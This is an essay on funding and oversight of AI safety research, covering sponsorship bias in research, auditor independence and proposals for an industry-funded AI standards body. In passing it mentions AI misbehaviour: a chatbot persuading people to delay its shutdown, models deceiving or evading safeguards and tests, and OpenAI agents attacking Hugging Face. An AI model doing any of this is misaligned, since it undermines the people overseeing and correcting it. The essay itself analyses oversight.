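How much research people can do depends on more than money. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Asterisk magazine's editors expect AI wealth to arrive faster than anyone can absorb it and ask whether donors can find enough capable people to run new organisations. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", in a report that KSL republished.

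Training new researchers takes years. Suppose 60 professors can each supervise two new doctoral students in AI safety every year, and each student costs $100,000 a year. The first 120 students would cost $12 million a year. A donor who offers $120 million cannot get 1,200 well-supervised students, because there are still only 60 professors. If a tenth of each year's graduates become supervisors, the number of supervisors will grow, but the first new ones will not be ready for about five years. Giving $20 million a year for a decade might therefore do more for the field than giving $200 million in one year.

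Donors could instead hire people who already have the skills, though many of them work for developers. Roger Grosse, who studies how training data causes unexpected behaviour in AI systems, divides his time between the University of Toronto and Anthropic's alignment team. Berger says public institutes have had trouble keeping staff. A foundation that pays high salaries to attract researchers from a government institute may add little to the total amount of research. Irving would still see a gain if the researchers came from a developer that already employed many similar people.

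Computing is scarce for some purposes but not for most safety experiments. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most computing had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100 equivalents were operating then, so a team using 2,000 would need one in every 8,000. But the hourly price of a chip rose by about 30 percent in 2026. Epoch also considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's computing and expand theirs a third faster than the world total each year. They would use about 80 percent of it within five years, and outsiders might then have to bid against them for chips.

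Money from other funders helps even less with access to models. Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI brought it in. Coefficient had paid for much of Redwood's capacity, but it could not have bought the records of what OpenAI's agents did. For many questions, researchers can instead download open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that determine how the models behave. Epoch considers models such as DeepSeek's not too far behind the leading ones. But open-weight models would not help anyone find out whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous.

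Somebody also has to choose the projects. If one experienced grant-maker can responsibly handle $20 million a year, a philanthropy needs 100 of them to give away $2 billion a year. Larger grants would reduce that number but favour organisations that are already big. Some of the best new ideas may come from a group that needs only $300,000 and has never applied for a grant. Such a group also needs a fund open when it is ready to apply. The Alignment Project is closed to applications, and the British institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

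### When company money would be indispensable

Grant-making funds could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing what happens to the proposals they reject. Suppose reviewers judge 200 proposals worth supporting and the fund can afford 60. More money would then produce more research, and a company's gift could be valuable even if it posed some risk to independence. If reviewers find only 65 good proposals, or if successful applicants cannot hire the people they need, another $100 million from a developer would achieve much less.

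Evidence of what happens when a company stops giving would also help. If all of OpenAI's $7.5 million went into the Alignment Project's first round, it made up about a fifth of the money, enough for roughly a dozen average projects. Other funders could probably replace that sum. If OpenAI stopped giving and others replaced its money within a year, with the same kinds of project continuing, its funding would have been useful but not necessary. Developers would have a much stronger claim that the field needs them if the dozen projects disappeared and nobody took up their questions.

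The most informative test would be for researchers to develop safety methods on small or open-weight models and have a developer try the same methods, unchanged, on its newest one. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the newest models are much bigger than that. If cheap experiments reliably predict what happens in the strongest systems, philanthropies and governments can pay for most of the research. If the predictions are often wrong, researchers will need the developers' own models and enough chips to run them. In that case, the companies' cooperation would be harder to replace than their money, though a government could still buy the chips and pass a law requiring access to the models.

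## Whether company funding changes what researchers study and find

Outside researchers who take a developer's money or study its models may do different work as a result. The best evidence on this comes from medicine and nutrition, where reviewers have compared the findings of company-funded studies with those of other studies. Researchers in computing have mostly counted how many of their colleagues have ties to companies, which does not show whether those ties changed anyone's findings.

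### How a funder can affect research

Funders first influence research by choosing which questions to study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an examination of projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40 percent dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10 percent with eating highly processed food. Even if all these studies are correct, their readers will hear far more about exercise than about highly processed food.

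A funder can also pick researchers whose methods already suit it. For example, ten laboratories might look for the same flaw in AI models. Five use a quick test that finds it in 20 percent of models, and five use a slow test that finds it in 60 percent. Each laboratory does ten studies a year, so 40 of the 100 studies report the flaw. A developer that prefers the quick test then pays for those five laboratories to do twice as many studies. Now 50 of 150 studies report the flaw, so the share has fallen from 40 to 33 percent, although no laboratory has changed its methods or views.

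Joseph Bak-Coleman and three co-authors discuss this effect, known as "industrial selection", in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They point out that it can grow over time, because researchers with grants publish more, win promotion and gain influence over what others study.

The design of a study can favour the sponsor too. A 2006 overview found that most company-funded drug trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials cannot show whether a rival's drug works better. An AI developer could similarly pay outsiders to compare its new model only with its previous one.

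A study's findings also depend on what researchers choose to measure. When X, then called Twitter, studied whether fact-checking notes from users slowed the spread of misinformation, it counted only engagement that came after a note appeared on a post. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors object that most of the sharing had already happened by then. If the study had counted all the sharing, the notes would have looked much less useful.

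A company that holds the data decides which questions outsiders can answer, and it can avoid collecting data that might embarrass it. Four Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children who used its virtual-reality devices. They also accused Meta of deleting evidence of harm. Meta replied that it would have made any such deletions to protect children's privacy.

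Researchers can describe the same result in different ways. If a chatbot persuades 30 of 100 volunteers to delay its shutdown, one researcher might write that most people resist an AI's arguments and another that nearly a third give in. Both statements are true, but they would leave a legislator with different impressions.

Finally, a company can influence which results anyone sees, as former employees say Google DeepMind did with its in-house research. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and they suspect the company had tried other measures. If a company tests ten useless measures and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent. Publishing only that result would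 mislead readers, even if every statement in the paper were true.

Very little of this influence requires dishonesty. A company can openly choose convenient questions and researchers, who can sincerely believe in their methods and their reading of the results. The choice of what to publish can also be innocent, since a failed experiment often seems too dull to write up. People are dishonest when they conceal a result they know matters, or quietly change a study's plan to get a better result. Catching dishonest researchers would therefore remove only a small part of a funder's influence.

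### Evidence from drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, brought together the medical evidence. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of health research. The reviewers searched for papers up to early 2015 and included 75 that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

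The reviewers expressed the differences as risk ratios, where 1 means a result was equally common in sponsored and other studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
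| Conclusions agree with the study's results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. That is a substantial difference, but many sponsored studies would still have unfavourable results. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. They could conclude almost nothing about harms, because the confidence interval includes large differences in either direction.

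The ratio of 0.83 is the most direct evidence that sponsorship is associated with generous interpretation of results. If conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. The ratio comes from just six papers, however.

Careless work does not explain the difference. The reviewers found that sponsored and other studies were equally likely to show the usual signs of a badly run trial, such as failing to assign patients to treatments at random, losing track of patients, or reporting only some of the outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment.

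These checks show whether researchers ran a trial properly, but not whether it was the right trial to run. A company could compare its new painkiller with a placebo, assign every patient at random, keep everyone blind and report every result. The trial would pass all the checks, but doctors still wouldn't know whether the new drug was better than the one they already prescribed. Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

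*Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that, of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, five found that company funding was associated with positive results and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, so these counts are weak evidence for or against a link.

Research on animals has even produced the opposite result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal tests of cholesterol-lowering drugs and found that company-funded studies reported smaller benefits. One plausible reason is that companies may want accurate results more than favorable ones at this stage, because a company that overestimates a drug in animals will waste a great deal of money testing it on people.

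### Evidence from studies of drinks

Nutrition researchers have found a larger difference in a much smaller sample. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles about the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk, published between 1999 and 2003. Two of the researchers classified each article's conclusion without knowing who had funded the article, and another classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. Otherwise, a researcher who expected bias could easily have read an ambiguous conclusion as favoring the sponsor.

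Only 111 of the articles declared a sponsor. Of these, 22 percent were funded only by industry, 47 percent had no industry funding, and the rest had mixed support. The clearest result came from 35 studies that tested a drink or one of its components on people or human tissue and got either all or none of their funding from industry. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) reports that none of the 16 industry-funded studies reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the other 19.

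Across all article types, Lesser and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 7.61 for a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. Odds are the number of favourable articles divided by the number of unfavourable ones, so this ratio does not mean that industry-funded articles were 7.61 times as likely to be favourable. Among the 35 studies, all 16 industry-funded ones avoided an unfavourable conclusion, as did 12 of the other 19. The industry-funded studies were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to avoid one, which is much closer to the ratios in the drug review.

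The sample of 35 studies was also very small. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.27 to 45.73, so the true effect could be slight or very large. If two of the 16 industry-funded studies had come out unfavourable, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

*A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* covered three journals and found that statistically significant results were more common in studies that reported no funding than in those with industry funding. This does not contradict Lesser's finding, because a significant result may be bad news for a sponsor, for example if it shows that a drink raises blood pressure.

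### Why an association does not show that money changed anyone's conclusion

The ten laboratories show how company funding could be correlated with results that favor the company without changing the result of any study. The developer paid for 50 extra studies, all using the quick test, and 20 percent of them reported the flaw, compared with 40 percent of the other 100 studies. A reviewer would correctly find that company-funded studies were half as likely to report the flaw, even though each laboratory would have obtained the same results with a different funder.

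A company might also sponsor only the trials it expects to succeed, in which case a favourable result could still be true. Lesser and colleagues found some evidence of such selection. Every article funded only by industry was about a drink that the sponsor sold or that competed with the sponsor's product. They also thought that researchers might design studies to suit sponsors, or that researchers or sponsors might delay or withhold unfavourable results. The articles were too varied for them to tell which of these had happened.

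How to fix the problem depends on its cause. If companies select laboratories whose work suits them, having someone else make the selection would help. That would do little if researchers soften their conclusions because they hope for another grant. In both cases, a doctor or legislator who relies on the published studies gets the same slanted evidence.

Scientists have other biases, such as loyalty to a theory or a wish for fame. Lesser and colleagues argue that these tend to cancel out, because one researcher may build a career on a theory and another on refuting it, whereas industry funding keeps pushing research in the same direction. This argument is weaker where companies compete, since a milk producer may be happy to pay for research on the harms of soft drinks. AI developers might likewise welcome research on the flaws of a rival's model, but all of them would dislike a finding that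 no such model is safe to sell.

### What researchers have measured in computing

Abdalla and Abdalla used websites and published CVs to examine the funding of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could determine whether professors had received grants or awards from large technology companies in 149 cases, and 77 of those professors had. That is 52 percent of the professors with known funding and 29 percent of the total. If all the professors with unknown funding had taken such money, the share would be 73 percent. The 52 percent figure may well be too high, because one company award on a CV was enough to count a professor as funded, while a missing CV was not counted as evidence that a professor had no such funding.

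The "large majority" that critics often quote from this study also includes professors with much looser ties, those who had company funding as students or had once worked for a company as an intern or consultant. By that measure, 84 percent of the professors with known histories had a tie, or 47 percent of all the professors. Among the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose histories were known, 32 had a tie. Abdalla and Abdalla think repeated pleasant contact with companies may lead people to adopt the companies' views, though they do not suggest that a student fellowship biases someone ten years later.

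Abdalla and Abdalla compare these ties with the tobacco industry's funding of health research, some of which went through a supposedly independent research council. The comparison helps show what a biased funder might do. But lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives, and Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they have no such proof about technology companies. They also say they chose tobacco partly because readers' dislike of it would make them look harder at technology funding, which may make the comparison more persuasive but doesn't add evidence.

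Their answer to one common objection is stronger. Some computer scientists told them that peer review, in which other experts check a paper before publication, would protect the field from bias. But medicine also has peer review, and company-funded studies there are still more favourable to the funder. Google itself has questioned a watchdog group's critical research because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, paid for it.

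Two later studies covered far more papers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65 percent of them, and the share reached 36 percent in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg count every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the work. Their count misses professors who have company grants but no company post.

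*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* measured funding more directly, from the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10 percent of the papers from 2018 to 2022. This is much lower than Bosten and Kleinberg's figure, partly because acknowledgements do not always list an author's employer as a funder. About 12 percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite recent work and other company-funded papers.

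These citation results measure how much attention papers get. If researchers read and cite company-funded papers more, the companies may gain influence over what the field studies next. But a paper can also attract citations because it is good or because a famous company promoted it. The citation results don't show whether another funder would have changed a paper's conclusion.

Neither Abdalla and Abdalla nor the two larger studies compared the conclusions of researchers with and without company money. Three researchers among the 17 people interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* questioned the rigour or neutrality of industry research, but they were giving opinions, not measuring bias.

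### Meta's study of the 2020 election

The best-documented collaboration between a technology company and outside researchers took place at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Before the 2020 American election, Meta's researchers and a group of academics began studying how the two platforms affected voters. In one experiment, they removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had not paid the academics and that they had "full operational and intellectual independence".

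The first results appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reports that changes to the platforms' algorithms strongly affected what people saw but did not shift their political attitudes. Removing reshared posts reduced users' political knowledge.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was an independent observer of the whole project. He judged the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, and thought their results trustworthy. But he told Tech Policy Press that he did not want future collaborations to copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". The academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions, but Meta held all the data and gave them only certain kinds, according to *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change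 Beliefs, Researchers Say*, a report republished by the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

Wagner also thought the order of publication might serve the company. Meta's researchers expected the experiments with users' feeds to show only small effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he suggests one possible reading is that the project's first big news would be that the platforms did not harm democracy enough to need a lot of new rules. The project was still producing papers in May 2025, when Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) released another, so legislators who formed their opinion in 2023 had seen only part of the work.

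Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, then wrote that the results added to research finding little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization or have meaningful effects on political attitudes. Academics who had produced the studies disagreed with this interpretation, Tech Policy Press reports, but their final say over the papers did not extend to Meta's public statements.

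A later dispute concerns an experiment in which people stopped using the platform before the election. Votes for Donald Trump were 2.6 percent lower among them. If leaving had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5 percent of the time (a p-value of 0.015). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But this project tested many outcomes, and on average about one in 20 outcomes with no real effect will fall below that threshold by chance. The researchers therefore applied a correction, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and reported that the result was not significant.

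Bak-Coleman and his co-authors object that Meta has used looser statistical standards for findings that favor it. Meta accepted p-values below 0.1 in its own research on whether Facebook improves well-being, and used the usual threshold of 0.05 in its studies showing that Facebook increases voter turnout. The uncorrected result on Trump's votes would have been statistically significant by either standard.

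The objection shows that a company can make its products look better through a series of individually defensible choices, but not that the election researchers made a mistake. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the stricter standard may reflect only the academics' caution. The inconsistency would be better evidence of bias if the same people had chosen both standards after seeing the results. A result that narrowly misses statistical significance also does not show that there was no effect.

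Bak-Coleman and his co-authors make another criticism that could matter more. Participants leave a platform, or lose one of its features, for only a short time, while polarization may take years to build up. A few weeks away might not undo it. Their friends also keep using the platform, so it may still affect participants indirectly. For both reasons, even a flawless experiment could miss most of the harm.

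### How far this applies to coexistence research

Testing a developer's model is much like running a drug trial. In both, a company sells the product being tested, a good result helps sales, and the testers make many choices that could affect the outcome. Testers given two hours to get past a model's safeguards will find fewer weaknesses than testers given two weeks, but the developer could truthfully call either test independent. The medical evidence is a good reason to be wary of these tests, especially if the developer has to pass one before it may release the model, as it might with a paid auditor.

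A funder has far fewer ways to influence a finding when it is a theorem about alignment. Suppose a mathematician proves that a weak AI system can always catch a stronger one in a lie, provided the stronger one cannot tell when somebody is testing it. Other mathematicians can check the proof, and whether it is right doesn't depend on who paid for it. Funding could still affect which theorem the mathematician tries to prove and which assumptions seem reasonable. The company could also announce that mathematicians had solved the problem of deception and leave out the condition.

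Much alignment research lies between these cases. A developer looking for a method for its next model may want to know if the method does not work, much as a drug company may want accurate results from animal tests. This makes funding early experiments seem safer than funding final tests. But a drug company loses its investment when a useless drug fails in human trials, while a developer might sell a model for years before anyone discovered that its safety method did not work. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that there is less evidence about basic science than about clinical trials, and describes the existing evidence as "not reassuring".

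Research on society may be more like the studies of drinks. An economist who studies whether AI will destroy jobs has to choose the occupations, the period and the comparison, and then decide how alarming the result is. An AI developer has an obvious interest in the answer, and these decisions leave obvious room for an interpretation that favors it. The case for keeping company money out is stronger here than in mathematics, and the work is also usually cheaper for someone else to fund.

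It can be hard to tell which findings favour an AI developer. A drug company benefits from a finding that its drug works. A developer might benefit from a finding that its model is safe, but also from a finding that AI is so dangerous that governments should keep small competitors out. A reviewer who counted only reassuring findings as favourable to developers could miss bias toward alarming ones.

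### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could adapt Lesser's method to AI safety. They would collect several hundred papers that test a model or a safety method, and people who did not know the funders would classify each paper's conclusion. A second group would identify who supplied the money, computing power and model access, and which conclusions would help each supplier. This group would have to look beyond the papers' own disclosures, because the main language-processing conferences do not require declarations of conflicts of interest, and Casper and colleagues found undisclosed company ties behind an article on AI policy.

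This would show whether company-funded papers were more favourable, but not why. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following the same researchers before and after they join a company. A similar comparison of researchers' work before and after their first company grant would rule out the possibility that companies had merely funded people who always reached convenient conclusions. It would leave open other explanations, such as a researcher taking a grant because her views had already changed.

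A better test would assign funders by lottery. Reviewers would choose a set of good proposals, and a random draw would then decide which received a developer's money and which received the same amount from a government. Every researcher would know who was funding them. The organisers would register each study at the start and follow it to the end, so that unpublished results counted too. If the company-funded studies still had more favourable results, the funder's identity would be the likely cause.

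Such an experiment would have to be large. If half of the government-funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, and company money had the effect the drug review suggests, the organisers would need about 210 studies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The first round of The Alignment Project supported just over 60 projects in total, so several funds would have to take part, or one would have to continue the lottery for years.

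The lottery also would not measure a developer's power to choose questions and researchers, because the reviewers would make those choices before the draw. A finding of no difference would therefore show only that the money had not influenced the researchers, and the developer might still be shaping the field through the proposals it normally prefers to fund. Measuring that would require comparing the proposals that developers accept with those they reject. Bosten and Kleinberg have published their data and suggested starting more simply, by checking whether papers with company authors cover different topics or present their findings differently.

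## Whether developers can pay for their own oversight

Company money can do more damage in oversight than in research, because an overseer often judges a model only once, shortly before its release, and few outsiders have enough access to repeat the work. An unfavourable judgement can also delay a product.

Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than the overseer's fee. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give what they call very uncertain estimates that a basic audit of a leading AI system might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. If a new model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue of about $122 million a day, holding it back for a month would cost about $366 million. The company would therefore care far more about whether an auditor is lenient or strict than about how much the auditor charges.

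A developer that chooses its own auditor can get a lenient one without bribing anyone. Suppose three honest auditors offer to examine a model. One would test it for two weeks, another would test it for six, and the third would not approve it without seeing the training records. The developer will probably hire the first. The other two will lose business until they ask for less, so the whole profession may become lenient even if every auditor is honest.

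Who chooses the overseer may therefore matter as much as who pays. The two effects are hard to separate because the company that pays for an audit usually also chooses the auditor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Economists changed both at once in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and measured the effect. Since 1996, the state has required factories that could pollute heavily to file an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains.

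Under the rules described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the state pollution board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

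The experiment covered all 473 factories that had to file these audits in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges also repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

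In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year, the colleges also repeated some readings at factories under the old system, where the auditors had not known that anyone might check them.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were over it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which made them less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

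| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though some auditors clearly kept inventing figures. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

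Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest fall relative to the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, the board had cut off utilities to about one factory in ten. An honest audit of an AI model would have much less effect if nobody had the power to act on it.

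### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from the common pool alone. The auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, faced a real chance of a repeat check, and did not need to please a factory to keep its business. Any of these could have made them more honest.

The researchers argue that the changes reinforced one another. Without repeat checks, a better-paid auditor could still have taken bribes. Checks alone would have done little while factories chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors work. Choosing auditors by lot would not have helped if the fee was too low to cover the measurements. Some evidence also suggests that linking pay to accuracy improved reports further in the second year, but it did not come from random assignment.

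To measure the effect of payment alone, researchers would need another group of factories that chose their own auditors but had the pool pay them. Those auditors would still want the factories to rehire them, so their reports might improve very little.

The money in the pool also came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a pool financed by the polluters, which would be the equivalent of an industry-funded overseer for AI. Such a pool could probably work almost as well if a fixed rule set each company's payment, because no company could then punish an auditor by paying less. But the companies might still press together for a weaker system.

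Repeat checks would be harder to run on AI auditors. Two technicians measuring one chimney with the same instrument should get similar readings, but two teams testing a model may find different dangers simply because one team is better at provoking them. The developer may also have changed the model before the second team arrives, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model for the second team, and even then a disagreement would not prove that the first team had been lenient.

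### Hassabis's industry-funded regulator

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the body. He favored industry funding because the body would need to attract world-class technical staff and have enough computing power to test models on a large scale.

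At first, developers would voluntarily share their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

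Hassabis proposed some safeguards against the companies' influence. The developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. He told Axios that most of the board should be independent and that it should include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

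His reasons for using industry money are only partly convincing. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can attract specialists, even if keeping them is harder. The cost of computing is a better reason, because it can be much higher than the cost of salaries. But a government could charge developers a fee to cover computing and still decide how to spend the money.

The proposal also leaves open how much each developer would pay. If four developers each gave $25 million a year voluntarily, one that failed a test could leave, cutting the budget by a quarter. A compulsory fee would remove that threat, though the body would still depend on money from an industry that wanted to pass its tests.

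### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which can also review FINRA's penalties. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them.

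Most firms that trade shares for the public have to join FINRA, so a broker that dislikes its inspectors cannot hire more lenient ones. This avoids the worst feature of the old Gujarat system, but brokers still share an interest in weak enforcement, and several critics believe that FINRA's enforcement is weak as a result.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to obey the rules. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but in the first year it had this power it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation and may have an interest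 in finding fault, but it based its count on public information.

None of this proves that the brokers' money made FINRA lenient. A tax-funded regulator can also set low fines, and no one has compared FINRA with an otherwise identical taxpayer-funded body. But the complaints do suggest that federal supervision doesn't guarantee strict enforcement.

### Objections to the proposal, and Amodei's alternative

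Critics of Hassabis's plan made similar complaints. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that self-regulation would inevitably create conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the body's standards. Kahn adds that a country could still build a dangerous model for its own military, because such a model would never need permission to go on sale.

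Cohere, a smaller AI developer, raised the charge of a "cartel", a group of competitors that cooperate to protect themselves from competition. The charge has some merit, because the largest developers would pay for a body that tests their rivals' models and could ask everyone to slow down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

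Hassabis would exempt models below a certain level of capability and give open-source developers seats on the board. That would protect most small companies, but not one whose model was close to catching the leaders. An independent majority on the board and a federal supervisor could stop the large developers from writing tests to suit themselves. The charge of self-serving tests would be much more serious against a body with neither safeguard.

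Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the government to oversee AI developers itself. He proposes a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Under Hassabis's plan, the body's tests would start as voluntary and become compulsory later. The two men disagree mainly about who should have the final say, and a federal agency could still take industry money, as the Food and Drug Administration does when it charges drug companies fees to review their products.

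A government agency has its own weaknesses. The head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. That summer, the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, though it had no settled way of deciding when to do so. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

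### A standards body without the government

The administration seemed interested in Hassabis's idea at first. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that officials were considering an independent regulator to check models' safety, with advice from the industry. The SEC would have overseen it. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the regulator's effectiveness would depend on design choices people were already making.

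Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been holding working-group meetings since July to plan their own safety standards body, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Sam Altman said he would welcome federal safety requirements, but that the leading developers had to create a standards body even without the government's support. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way.

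Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the planned body's name and says it is still modeled on FINRA. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and intended to go ahead without government oversight. That would leave out an essential part of the FINRA model. The SEC can intervene if a FINRA inspector is too lenient, but nobody outside the industry would have that power over a purely private body. The companies would also find it harder to answer the charge that they are acting as a cartel.

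### The Hugging Face investigations

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, published investigations of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Their work shows how a developer can influence an investigation even when the investigators do not need its money.

OpenAI brought Redwood in, so the company under investigation helped to choose its investigator. Redwood was in a good position to be critical, however, thanks to its $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Even if OpenAI had paid Redwood $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for a basic audit, the fee would have equalled less than 2 percent of that grant. (A foundation's money can bring its own conflict of interest if its wealth depends on AI share prices.)

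Access was a more serious constraint, because only OpenAI could provide records of what its agents had done. An investigator may want to be invited back after the next accident, and a company that disliked the last report can choose someone else.

METR and Redwood both published reports under their own names, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's description of its own failure. But readers of a published report cannot see what its authors had to leave out. They can judge the omissions only if they know whether the developer could insist on cuts or only request them.

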